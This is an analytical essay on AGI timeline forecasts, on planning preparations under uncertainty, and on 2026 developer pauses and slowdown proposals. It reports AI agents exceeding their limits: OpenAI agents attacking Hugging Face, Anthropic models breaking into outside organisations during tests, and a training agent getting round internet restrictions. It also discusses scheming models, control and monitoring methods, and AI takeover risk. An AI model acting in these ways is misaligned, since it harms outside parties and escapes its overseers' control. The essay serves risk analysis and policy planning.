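Company leaders erred in the other direction. Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions, including Musk's. It judged only one correct, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The others included a warning by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete.

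Todd judges the leaders' forecasts less harshly. He finds that things they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. That range fits coding agents and similar products. Musk's forecast would still be wrong by that standard, since a year after his date no system clearly outperforms every human at everything.

### "AI 2027" and its timeline model

"AI 2027" is unusually easy to score because it describes events month by month. In February 2026 its writers judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario, according to Observer (2026). In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

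Kokotajlo uses the pace to adjust the scenario's dates. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's speed, or in early 2028 at 60%. Both dates imply a wait of about 20 months in the scenario itself, which becomes 27 months at 75% speed and 33 months at 60%.

The scenario did well on automated coding and on the gap between Chinese and American models, which it put at six months. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort as predicted, leading American companies had not reached the security level described, and the public cared much less about AI than expected. Lifland and colleagues call public attention their biggest error, though they suspect they chose a poor measure of it.

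The writers choose the measures and grade their own work, so an independent assessment could find a different pace. Todd also notes that the scenario described what the writers thought most likely, not their median forecast, which was later.

Events that matched the scenario so far do not prove that its original timeline model was sound. In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of that model. One objection was that the model gave substantial weight, without good evidence, to an accelerating time-horizon curve. Each doubling on that curve takes 10% less time than the last, so the starting point hardly affects the forecast.

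For example, suppose the first doubling takes four months. An AI with a 16-hour horizon would then reach a horizon of one working year in 21 months, while one with a one-minute horizon would need 33. The second AI's horizon starts almost a thousand times shorter, but it takes only a year longer to get there. If every doubling took four months, it would take more than three years longer. A model with this property can forecast a date in the near future from almost any data.

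The earlier model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. Lifland set his own median at 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. He still adds time for unknown mistakes in the newer model, but less, because the team has tested it more thoroughly.

The team's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved in late 2025 from about 2027 to about 2030. His median for an Automated Coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 by April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August it had moved to November 2027, before the sharper revision of 10 November. Willingness to change course is a good sign, but a median that moves two years in eight months should have a wide range around it.

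### How much the scores prove

Forecasters' accuracy about next year's benchmarks has so far been of little help in judging who is right about AGI. Someone who underestimates every benchmark could still be right that AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better than people who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* likewise finds that short-range accuracy was not related to people's views of long-range risk.

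The scores also provide less independent evidence than the number of questions suggests, because a single improvement in reasoning models can raise results in mathematics, programming and long software tasks together. If, for illustration, five questions had a correlation of 0.8 with one another, they would carry about as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or 1.2, independent questions. Todd's review covers only 18 months, during which the faster trend happened to continue. Had progress slowed in 2025, his cautious forecasts might have looked too bold.

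The choice of questions also affects how well forecasters score. AI Forecast Ledger records the most prominent predictions, which tend to be extreme, and so finds mostly failures. Benchmark questions favour skills that developers are working on and that computers can score. OpenAI even paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and answers. Questions about managing staff or running a business could have made the same forecasters look too optimistic.

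Older AGI forecasts offer little help. An analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 AI predictions, cited by Sarma and colleagues, found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past failures. The most reasonable use of the recent record is to correct short-range forecasts of test scores and revenue, where the errors are mostly in one direction. Because fast progress on tests is some evidence about AGI, the record also justifies a smaller shift towards earlier AGI dates, but not simply subtracting the years by which the benchmark forecasts were late.

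### Forecasts that change what happens

AGI forecasts can affect AI development. When investors expect AGI soon, they put more money into data centres, which brings more capable models closer. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies began to plan around it because they feared falling behind, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

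The size of the effect depends on how much extra spending the forecast prompts. Suppose optimism raises the growth of spending on the largest training run from 2x to 2.5x a year, while each year computation per dollar improves by 1.4x and algorithmic efficiency triples. Effective compute then grows 10.5-fold a year instead of 8.4-fold, and a 1,000x gap closes in 2.9 years instead of 3.2, or about four months sooner. A wider gap would increase the time saved.

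Investment in AI is weaker evidence about timelines than it first appears, because the companies that spend most are often the ones that make the boldest forecasts. Their spending is therefore not an independent check on their predictions. Companies also spend to compete with rivals, even when they think AGI is probably far away.

Forecasts can delay AGI too. Pessimistic ones may discourage investment, and frightening ones may lead governments to restrict development. The dates in a warning such as "AI 2027" could then prove too early because people acted on it.

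## How the expected date changes which preparations are worth making

Companies, governments and researchers have to prepare for AGI before anyone knows when it will arrive. Some preparations, such as better monitoring of AI agents, can help within months, while others, such as a treaty, usually take years. The expected date therefore affects which work should come first.

### The value of a preparation

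The value of a preparation depends on the chance of each arrival date, whether the work will be ready by then, how much it would help, and how many other people are already doing it. In symbols,

expected value = p₁ × f₁ × b₁ × m₁ + p₂ × f₂ × b₂ × m₂ + …,

with one term for each possible date. Here p is the probability of the date, f is the chance of finishing in time, b is the benefit of the finished work, and m is the share of that benefit that nobody else would have provided.

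In this invented example, AGI could arrive early, in a middle period or late, and a team can choose a quick project or one that takes five years. The first three columns show each project's benefit for each arrival period, after allowing for f and m. The last two show its expected value under two sets of odds for those periods.

| Project | Early | Middle | Late | Value at 30/30/40 | Value at 60/20/20 |
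|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 10 | 6 | 3 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Five-year | 0 | 8 | 14 | 8.0 | 4.4 |

At the first set of odds, the quick project is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.0, and the five-year project is better. At the second set, the quick project is better. If middle and late arrival are equally likely, the two projects tie when early arrival has a 39% chance. Two people who put that chance at 10% and 35% disagree a lot about timelines, but both should still choose the five-year project.

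The best project for a team can also depend on what other teams are doing. Suppose a second team on the quick project would add only half as much as the first. At odds of 60/20/20, the second team would add 3.9 on the quick project and 4.4 on the five-year project. Two teams should therefore do one project each, even though a single team should choose the quick one.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to start early

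An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord gave one main reason to postpone work on such risks. People are "nearsighted" about the future, so they may spend years on the wrong danger, or on a problem others would have solved anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done right away would be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research later.

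Other kinds of work are worth more if done early. Changing a movement's direction sooner prevents more wasted effort, and people who learn a skill early have longer to use it. Recruitment can grow exponentially for a while, because new members recruit others. Ord thought an hour spent early on building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work.

Some research also has to happen in sequence, so adding people cannot speed it up much. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* gives an example from arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to destroy some of their nuclear bombers in a way the other could verify, and eventually somebody thought of sawing the aircraft in half where spy planes would see the pieces. Ord says people have such ideas only after thinking about a problem for a long time. He is less sure how early this kind of work has to start, since his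 examples from business suggest a couple of years at most.

In 2014 Ord advised putting the next decade's effort mainly into direction, skills and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave roughly human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040.

That advice is weaker if AGI is expected sooner. If a field grows 20% a year (an invented rate), it becomes 95 times larger in 25 years but only 1.4 times larger in two. Nearsightedness also matters less, because an AGI built within two years would probably resemble the models that researchers can already study.

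### Urgent work and slow work

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research proposes two minimum goals for a company that expects AGI by 2027 and will accept a delay of no more than three months. The company must protect its model weights to at least the fourth of RAND's five security levels. It must also make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research is not successfully scheming, which means pursuing its own goals while hiding this from its developers. The company could then use that AI to do perhaps a century's worth of safety research in less than a year.

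Hobbhahn puts these measures first:

- Keep the model's written reasoning readable and true to how it actually reaches decisions, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary use or makes high-stakes use five times as expensive.
- Monitor agents closely. A smaller model can check each action and the reasoning behind it, and simple calculations on the main model's internal activity can look for signs of deception at almost no extra cost.
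- Develop "control" methods, which assume that the model is scheming and try to prevent harm anyway.
- Study when and why models scheme, and test whether the monitoring and control methods work.
- Strengthen physical and computer security, and give security staff new models about three months before outside customers get them.

His second tier includes basic alignment research, which looks for reliable ways to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He wants this research to continue but thinks it is too risky to rely on in a plan that has only two or three years. He suggests that researchers might do better to write a hundred project proposals for AI systems to carry out later.

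Some urgent preparations take a long time. Hobbhahn doubts that a company could reach the highest RAND security level in two or three years, and some of the protections it will need when AI automates research may take years to develop. A company that waits until those protections feel necessary will not have them in time. Hobbhahn calls his plan low-effort and little more than an attempt to try everything, so its order of priorities is more useful than its details.

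The plan also assumes that governments will not act in time. In the online discussion of *What's the short timeline plan?*, one commenter calls this assumption plausible but says it leaves out a lot of useful work. A list of work aimed at governments, from the same discussion, includes demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, briefings for senior officials, emergency preparedness, and detailed proposals that officials could use if they suddenly became more worried. Another commenter thinks the United States and China could agree on a treaty in a few weeks to a year once they were alarmed enough.

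Even a rapid treaty would need a lot of preparation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes an agreement designed to work even if each side tries to cheat. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate all existing ones, and move them into data centres that both could audit. Diplomats are unlikely to work out such arrangements during a crisis, so designing and testing them is worthwhile even for someone who expects AGI soon.

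The table gives rough judgements of how the main preparations compare.

| Preparation | Time before it helps | If AGI arrives within two years | If AGI takes ten years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of AI agents | Months | Very useful | Useful, but may need rebuilding for new systems |
| Emergency plans | Months | Very useful | Useful if somebody keeps them up to date |
| Security of model weights | Months for simple steps, years for the strongest | Very useful, but incomplete | Very useful |
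| Basic alignment research | Years | Little use unless AI can finish it | Potentially very useful |
| Training new researchers | One to six years | Little use, except short courses for experienced people | Very useful |
| Legislation and treaties | Usually years | Little use unless a crisis speeds them up | Very useful |

### Whether to act as if AGI will arrive early

Planners can give early arrival more weight than its probability would justify, as a hedge against the dates the world is least prepared for. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord recommends this to governments, academics and civil society. He thinks specialists in AI risk already do it, and may have gone beyond hedging to betting on an early date. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from three to 100 years away.

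A commenter in the online discussion of *Broad Timelines* replies that most people should focus on short timelines. The commenter puts the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five, and also argues that work does more good if AGI comes soon, because fewer people will have prepared, the danger will be greater, and people can plan for a world much like today's.

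*Timelines to what* quantifies this argument using Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of when the most important decisions about AI will occur. It counts decisions before 2029 three times as much as those between 2029 and 2036, and decisions after 2036 a third as much. This weighting raises the share for the years before 2029 from about 15% to 44%. A master's degree that looked worthwhile under the original estimates no longer does, because the student would miss the years that now count most.

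The conclusion depends heavily on those weights, and according to the essay, the arguments for higher weights are about as good as those for lower ones. In the worked example with odds of 30/30/40, the quick project matches the five-year one once early arrival counts 1.7 times as much as the other dates. If the quick project's score of 10 already reflects how few people will have prepared for early arrival, weighting early arrival more heavily for that reason counts the same factor twice.

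Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) challenges the argument itself. Leverage here means how much good a given effort would do if AGI arrived at a particular time, leaving aside how likely that time is. Forethought compares the full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It points out that preventing AI from seizing power, which it calls an AI takeover, is worth more if the future would otherwise go well:

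value of preventing takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover.

Two Forethought researchers estimated the last term for each date by multiplying the chances of avoiding four other kinds of failure. They estimated each chance assuming the world had avoided a takeover and the failures higher in the table. The table shows the first researcher's figures, with the second's totals below.

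| Chance of success | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controls nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a major war or engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| They avoid locking in mistakes and can bargain with others | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| First researcher's total | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
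| Second researcher's total | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Forethought gives the first researcher's total for 2045 as 0.14, but the four probabilities multiply to 0.16. The error doesn't affect the ranking, since 2035 comes out best for both researchers. On their estimates, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario is worth as much as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

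The researchers expect that more time would allow better preparation and a slower, more manageable transition, which helps explain why they rank 2035 above 2027. They rank 2045 lower mainly because they expect China to have more influence by then, and they think extreme concentration of power is more likely if an authoritarian country leads. They call many of their inputs guesses and say they could have ranked 2027 first if they had done the exercise on a different day. The estimates are poor evidence that 2035 is the best date to plan for, but they show that higher takeover risk is not enough to make early arrival the most important case.

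Forethought's advice depends on what a person can offer. Researchers and policymakers who already know the field can probably reduce the risk of AI takeover most by planning for AGI to arrive early, when skilled people will be scarcer than money. Donors may do better to plan for dates nearer 2035, because new organisations need time before they can spend tens of billions of dollars well. If AI progress is slower, donors may also have longer to pay for AI systems that can do safety research under human control.

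For work that would improve a future without a takeover, such as preventing coups that rely on AI, Forethought tentatively favours preparing for AGI in 2045. It expects takeover to be less likely on longer timelines, which makes such work more likely to matter. To use invented numbers, if the work would add five points to the value of a future without a takeover, and the chance of avoiding one were 60% with early AGI and 80% with late AGI, the work would be worth three points on average with early AGI and four with late AGI.

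The case for acting as if AGI will come early is fairly strong for experienced people who can start working on AI takeover risk immediately, and much weaker for donors or students.

The commenter on Ord's essay adds that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late dates is less often useful if AGI comes early. That seems right for monitoring methods and the experience researchers gain by developing them, but less so for work that depends on today's politicians or leading companies. Ord notes that by 2035 different companies could be leading, the core technology could be different, and China's chip industry could no longer need foreign suppliers.

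Uncertainty about the date also reduces the value of slow projects less than people may expect. According to a summary in the discussion of *Broad Timelines*, Ord estimates that a new book has about a one-in-five chance of appearing too late, which leaves about 80% of its expected value. That figure assumes the book is equally useful at every later date, and someone with a much earlier timeline would have to discount its value far more.

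### Rushed measures and failed warnings

Preparing too late could be worse than preparing too early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have paid for testing centres and technical staff that were probably useful anyway. Sarma and colleagues make this argument in their RAND report, but they don't think it justifies every precaution.

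They argue that the harm from hasty regulation is harder to see because nobody can count the research that companies abandoned. Compliance costs favour large companies over start-ups, restrictions on open-weight models can leave a few developers with more power, and badly written rules could prevent people from using AI for defence. Any extra spending on safety can also look justified if its supporters only have to mention a possible catastrophe.

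People who warn the public about AI also risk losing credibility. Ord expects some people to dismiss concerns about AI if 2027 passes without a transformation, because many news outlets reported "AI 2027" as a firm prediction instead of an illustrative scenario. Losing credibility would do the most harm if AGI arrived late, because those who gave the warning would still need officials to listen.

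To include this damage in the worked example, suppose a dramatic public campaign is worth 10 if AGI arrives early, 2 in the middle period and −4 if it arrives late. If middle and late arrival are equally likely, the campaign beats the five-year project only when early arrival has at least a 55% chance, whereas the original quick project needed 39%. Campaigners can reduce the damage by being honest about their uncertainty. Ord suggests telling people that leading forecasters "can't rule out" arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040.

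### Matching measures to evidence

Sarma and colleagues separate measures that are useful at almost any arrival date from those that depend on the date. The first group includes technical experts in government, the ability to test advanced models, systems for tracking AI progress, and forums for international coordination. The second includes strict near-term safety requirements, which make sense only if AGI arrives early, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs, which makes sense only if it arrives later. Language models wrote most of the first draft of their report, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

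The RAND framework links each kind of policy to the evidence that should guide it. Security policy should respond to what a model can do, because a model that could help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before it goes on sale. Officials therefore need access to models before release and should plan for the earlier of the plausible dates.

Economic policy can respond to measurable changes in jobs, wages and productivity. But governments need years to set up retraining programmes or change unemployment insurance, so these measures have to be in place beforehand. If AI automated many kinds of office work at once, retraining might not be enough, because comparable new jobs might not appear.

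Sarma and colleagues recommend steady support for AI research, computing infrastructure and talent whatever the timeline, because stopping and starting is costly. This is the least convincing part of the framework, because support that brings powerful AI closer might be sensible if AGI were decades away but dangerous if it were about to arrive before anyone could control it. Lifland and colleagues concluded from their November 2026 forecasts that an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, was extremely urgent. They don't think companies are on course to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe, and they fear that China could steal the method for training one.

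Governments can also agree in advance on developments that should make them reconsider their plans. Sarma and colleagues give two examples: AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either would count against the assumptions behind longer timelines.

Both signs need careful definitions. Mythos Preview's 16-hour time horizon falls well short of the first, and a high share of code contributions, such as Claude's at Anthropic, is not enough to show the second.

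For this reason, Sarma and colleagues advise against automatic "trip wires" that would commit a government to a particular response. They would instead use the signs to prompt a fresh assessment. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks, and no single result has caused a dramatic change in policy. People disagree about what it means when a system crosses a threshold, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully predict.

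A sign that AGI is approaching is useful only if it appears early enough to act on. If AI that can do several weeks' work appears a year before AGI, a company still has time to improve its monitoring, but a government doesn't have time to build a retraining system that takes three years. Preparations that take longer have to start earlier, when the evidence is weaker.

### When a long timeline is short for institutions

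"Long" AGI timelines leave less time for slow preparations than the name suggests. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, points out in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that industry leaders and traditional sceptics now mostly put human-level AI three to 20 years away. She argues that technical and policy work is needed now even if the later dates are right.

Expecting advanced AI within two decades used to be a bold position. Toner cites a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to argue that advanced AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. At the time, some people wanted to prepare because the technology might be only a couple of decades away, while others thought it was further off and that preparing was a waste of time. Many of today's sceptics expect AGI on about the same timeline as the people who called for preparation then.

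Institutions have not sped up to match. When Ord met the researcher Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. A new field that grew at the same pace would not be ready until around 2036.

Suppose a country needs three years to pass a law on advanced AI, two to set up a regulator and three for its staff to gain experience. The government can wait 12 years to start if AGI is 20 years away, but only two if AGI is ten years away. If AGI is three years away, there is not enough time for the full plan, and the government would do better to give emergency powers and more technical staff to an existing agency.

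## What developers and governments have done in response to short timelines

Anthropic expects AI to speed up its research further, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Companies that believe such forecasts should already be changing how they train, protect and release their models. Some have begun to, but most of the pauses in 2026 followed accidents or bad test results. Several of the main laws take effect too late for the earliest forecast dates.

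### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer names in advance, along with the safeguards it plans to have ready by the time its AI reaches that level. The developer can plan this way without predicting a date, but it must notice when its AI is getting close.

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is two years of ordinary progress in one year. For example, if models would normally gain 15 points a year on some index, they would have to gain 30.

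Anthropic has to compare its pace of progress with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling in pace, and the trend must be likely to lead to even faster progress. The company can meet the threshold by observing the doubling or by expecting it. The second option matters because benchmark scores are available only after the research behind them is finished.

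### How Anthropic's judgement changed

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It objected, among other things, that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. Nine months later, Anthropic gave that possibility as its reason for concluding that it had met its threshold.

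In August the company still judged that it had not met the threshold, although it privately estimated the speed-up at just below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, though Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then.

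Anthropic changed its position in the documents it filed before going public. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened once, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about the direction of the company's research.

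Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's news or policy pages. Investors can sue a company for omitting risks from a share prospectus, which may explain why the decision appeared there first.

Outsiders cannot judge whether the decision was right. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and it removed its forecasts for future models from METR's public report. The published scores are inconclusive. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez cites Toby Ord, who, like dprkay, allows for a one-off jump at Mythos and finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. But an early warning should come before proof, so it was reasonable to decide on incomplete evidence.

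### What the threshold commits Anthropic to

Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. In February 2026 the company rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It may rarely have such a lead when the leading American companies are only a few months apart.

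Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. These include the fourth of RAND's five security levels, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Thezvi describes the policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and Anthropic can change it at any time. Anthropic also promises a risk report every three to six months. If progress has doubled in speed, a six-month gap between reports now covers as much progress as a year did before.

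For its own part, Anthropic plans to do the following at the threshold:

- Record all critical AI development work, and use AI to look for threats from insiders, both people and AI systems.
- Carry out ambitious security research.
- Test systematically whether its models have harmful aims, partly by examining their internal workings.
- Search for ways round its own safeguards more effectively than all the outsiders it pays to find them.

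Anthropic had completed one of these goals before it announced that it had met the threshold. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that its automated search for weaknesses in the filters against biological weapons reached the required standard on 6 October. The target date was January 2027.

Anthropic was also already monitoring its AI agents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's main internal platform. A monitor checked each action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed the records afterwards, and about 50 urgent cases a week went to human reviewers. These figures show the scale of the monitoring, but they don't measure how many harmful actions it misses.

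Security will probably take longest. Rodriguez wants Anthropic to have defences that could stop the world's best-resourced hackers, but Hobbhahn doubts any company could reach that standard quickly.

### The pauses of 2026

The table lists the main pauses and delays at OpenAI and Anthropic. The August entries come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The September entries come from the Press Trust of India and Reuters. The sources for November are Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

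| Developer and month | What stopped | For how long | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The July attack |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier reinforcement learning tasks and external cybersecurity tests | Several weeks for the training tasks | Its models had broken into outside organisations during tests |
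| OpenAI, September | All other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards | An agent in training had got round limits on internet access |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model did not reliably stay within its permitted scope in tests |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January | A higher safety standard, with no incident |
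| Anthropic, November | General release of some frontier models | Until its defences against misuse improve | A higher safety standard |

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra followed a test result, and the other pauses in August and September followed incidents. These pauses show that companies will slow down somewhat after something goes wrong, but they are weak evidence that the companies believe in short timelines. A company that expected AGI in 2050 would also have good reason to stop a training run whose agents were escaping their restrictions.

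Anthropic's pretraining delay is the clearest case of a developer slowing down because of what it expects. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and said that no security or safety incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. Anthropic is using the time to protect its model weights and improve alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety projects, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

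The delay is modest. Smaller research projects continue, so Anthropic's next model may arrive less than six weeks late, although the company says it could extend the delay if it is unhappy with its progress in January. But if Anthropic is improving its models at twice the earlier rate, as METR estimates, six weeks of progress now equals up to 12 weeks at the earlier rate.

### Caution and expansion at the same company

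Anthropic has expanded quickly while calling for a slowdown. On 9 November it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The next day it disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It then raised $81.3 billion by selling shares, according to TV3's *„Claude“ kūrėja žengia į biržą*. OpenAI's Sam Altman had ruled out listing shares in 2026 as "ill-advised" amid safety concerns, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026).

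Like AI spending in general, the computing contracts are poor evidence of when Anthropic expects AGI. Only $70.7 billion falls due by September 2027, and much of the rest extends through 2045.

In one week of July, safety work took up about 6% of Anthropic's research computing and about 12% of the computing used for AI-driven research. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and points out that some safety research relies more on people than on chips. Even so, a company that plans to use AI to make AI safe will need to give that work a lot of computing power.

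thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, follows an exchange about this record between Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin's list of complaints includes the computing deals, the dropped pledge and a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Amodei replied with choices that had cost the company money or goodwill, such as delaying Mythos, filtering biology questions aggressively and supporting controls on chip exports. Both lists are largely accurate. They fit a company that takes the risk seriously but will not give up its place at the front.

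### Proposals to slow down

In September Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry together govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. AI company employees also called for a slowdown in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

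Anthropic adopted the first step on its own. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that six METR staff are to have this kind of access. But Anthropic decides what they may see, so they lack the independence of a bank examiner. thezvi supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turns these ideas into five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed firms would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. The other principles are embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement and control over the pace of the frontier.

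The limit on self-improvement would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Safety researchers could use the model as soon as the company approved it for internal work. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

Such a wait costs less time than its length suggests, because research continues with the older model. If the new model would make research s times as fast, work that takes w days with the old model would take w/s days with the new one. The delay is therefore

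w × (1 − 1/s).

If s is 1.5, a 60-day wait delays the next model by 20 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by less than five. If s is 3, the 60-day wait delays it by 40 days. The rule is sensibly designed for the problem because it slows development most when AI is speeding it up most. A 14-day wait, though, mainly gives a company time for checks.

Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that careful developers can make the risks very small. He hopes Anthropic's example will lead rivals to adopt its safety practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top", but he admits that a company at the frontier also speeds up the field. thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence too, and that Anthropic's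 best practices are still far from adequate.

Others want to go further. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, thinks AI systems could take control within six to 12 months. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published "AI 2040: Plan A" (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*), a scenario built around the US-Chinese agreement on AI chips described earlier. Such a treaty could produce a much longer delay than one company can, but no government has adopted the plan.

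### The case against slowing down

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, as Musk's xAI is now known, supported Amodei's call, according to The Indian Express. President Donald Trump and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in September. Slower growth in training would probably reduce Nvidia's chip sales.

Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. If each company holds back its own unsafe products, there is less need to slow the whole industry. This approach works for dangers a company can find before release, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-6.1 Astra. It works less well for research inside the company, where the most capable models are already in use and a cautious developer has to worry about rivals that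 don't wait.

Competition with China is a harder objection, and Amodei partly accepts it. He estimates that American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept working at full speed, a six-week delay by all the American leaders would use up between 12% and 23% of that lead, and a one-year pause would use up all of it. The objection is therefore strong against a long American pause and much weaker against short waiting periods. It is weakest against an agreement that includes China, provided each side can check that the other is complying.

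### Legal dates and forecast dates

The table sets the start dates of the main new laws beside forecasts from earlier sections.

| Date | Law | Forecast or target |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | |
| During 2027 | | The AI Futures forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher |
| December 2027 | The first delayed EU duties for high-risk AI begin | |
| 2028 | Illinois's audits begin | OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher (March) |
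| August 2028 | The remaining EU high-risk duties begin | Metaculus median for "weakly general AI", as of July 2026 |
| October 2032 | | Metaculus median for the "first general AI system", as of July 2026 |
| 2042 | | AI researchers' median for high-level machine intelligence, surveyed in 2024 |

If the Metaculus date for the harder question or the researchers' date is right, all these laws would be in force well before AGI. If the AI Futures forecasters are right about 2027, only the RAISE Act is certain to have taken effect before a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives. thezvi puts the probability of that outcome somewhat below 50%, which is still high enough for lawmakers to plan for.

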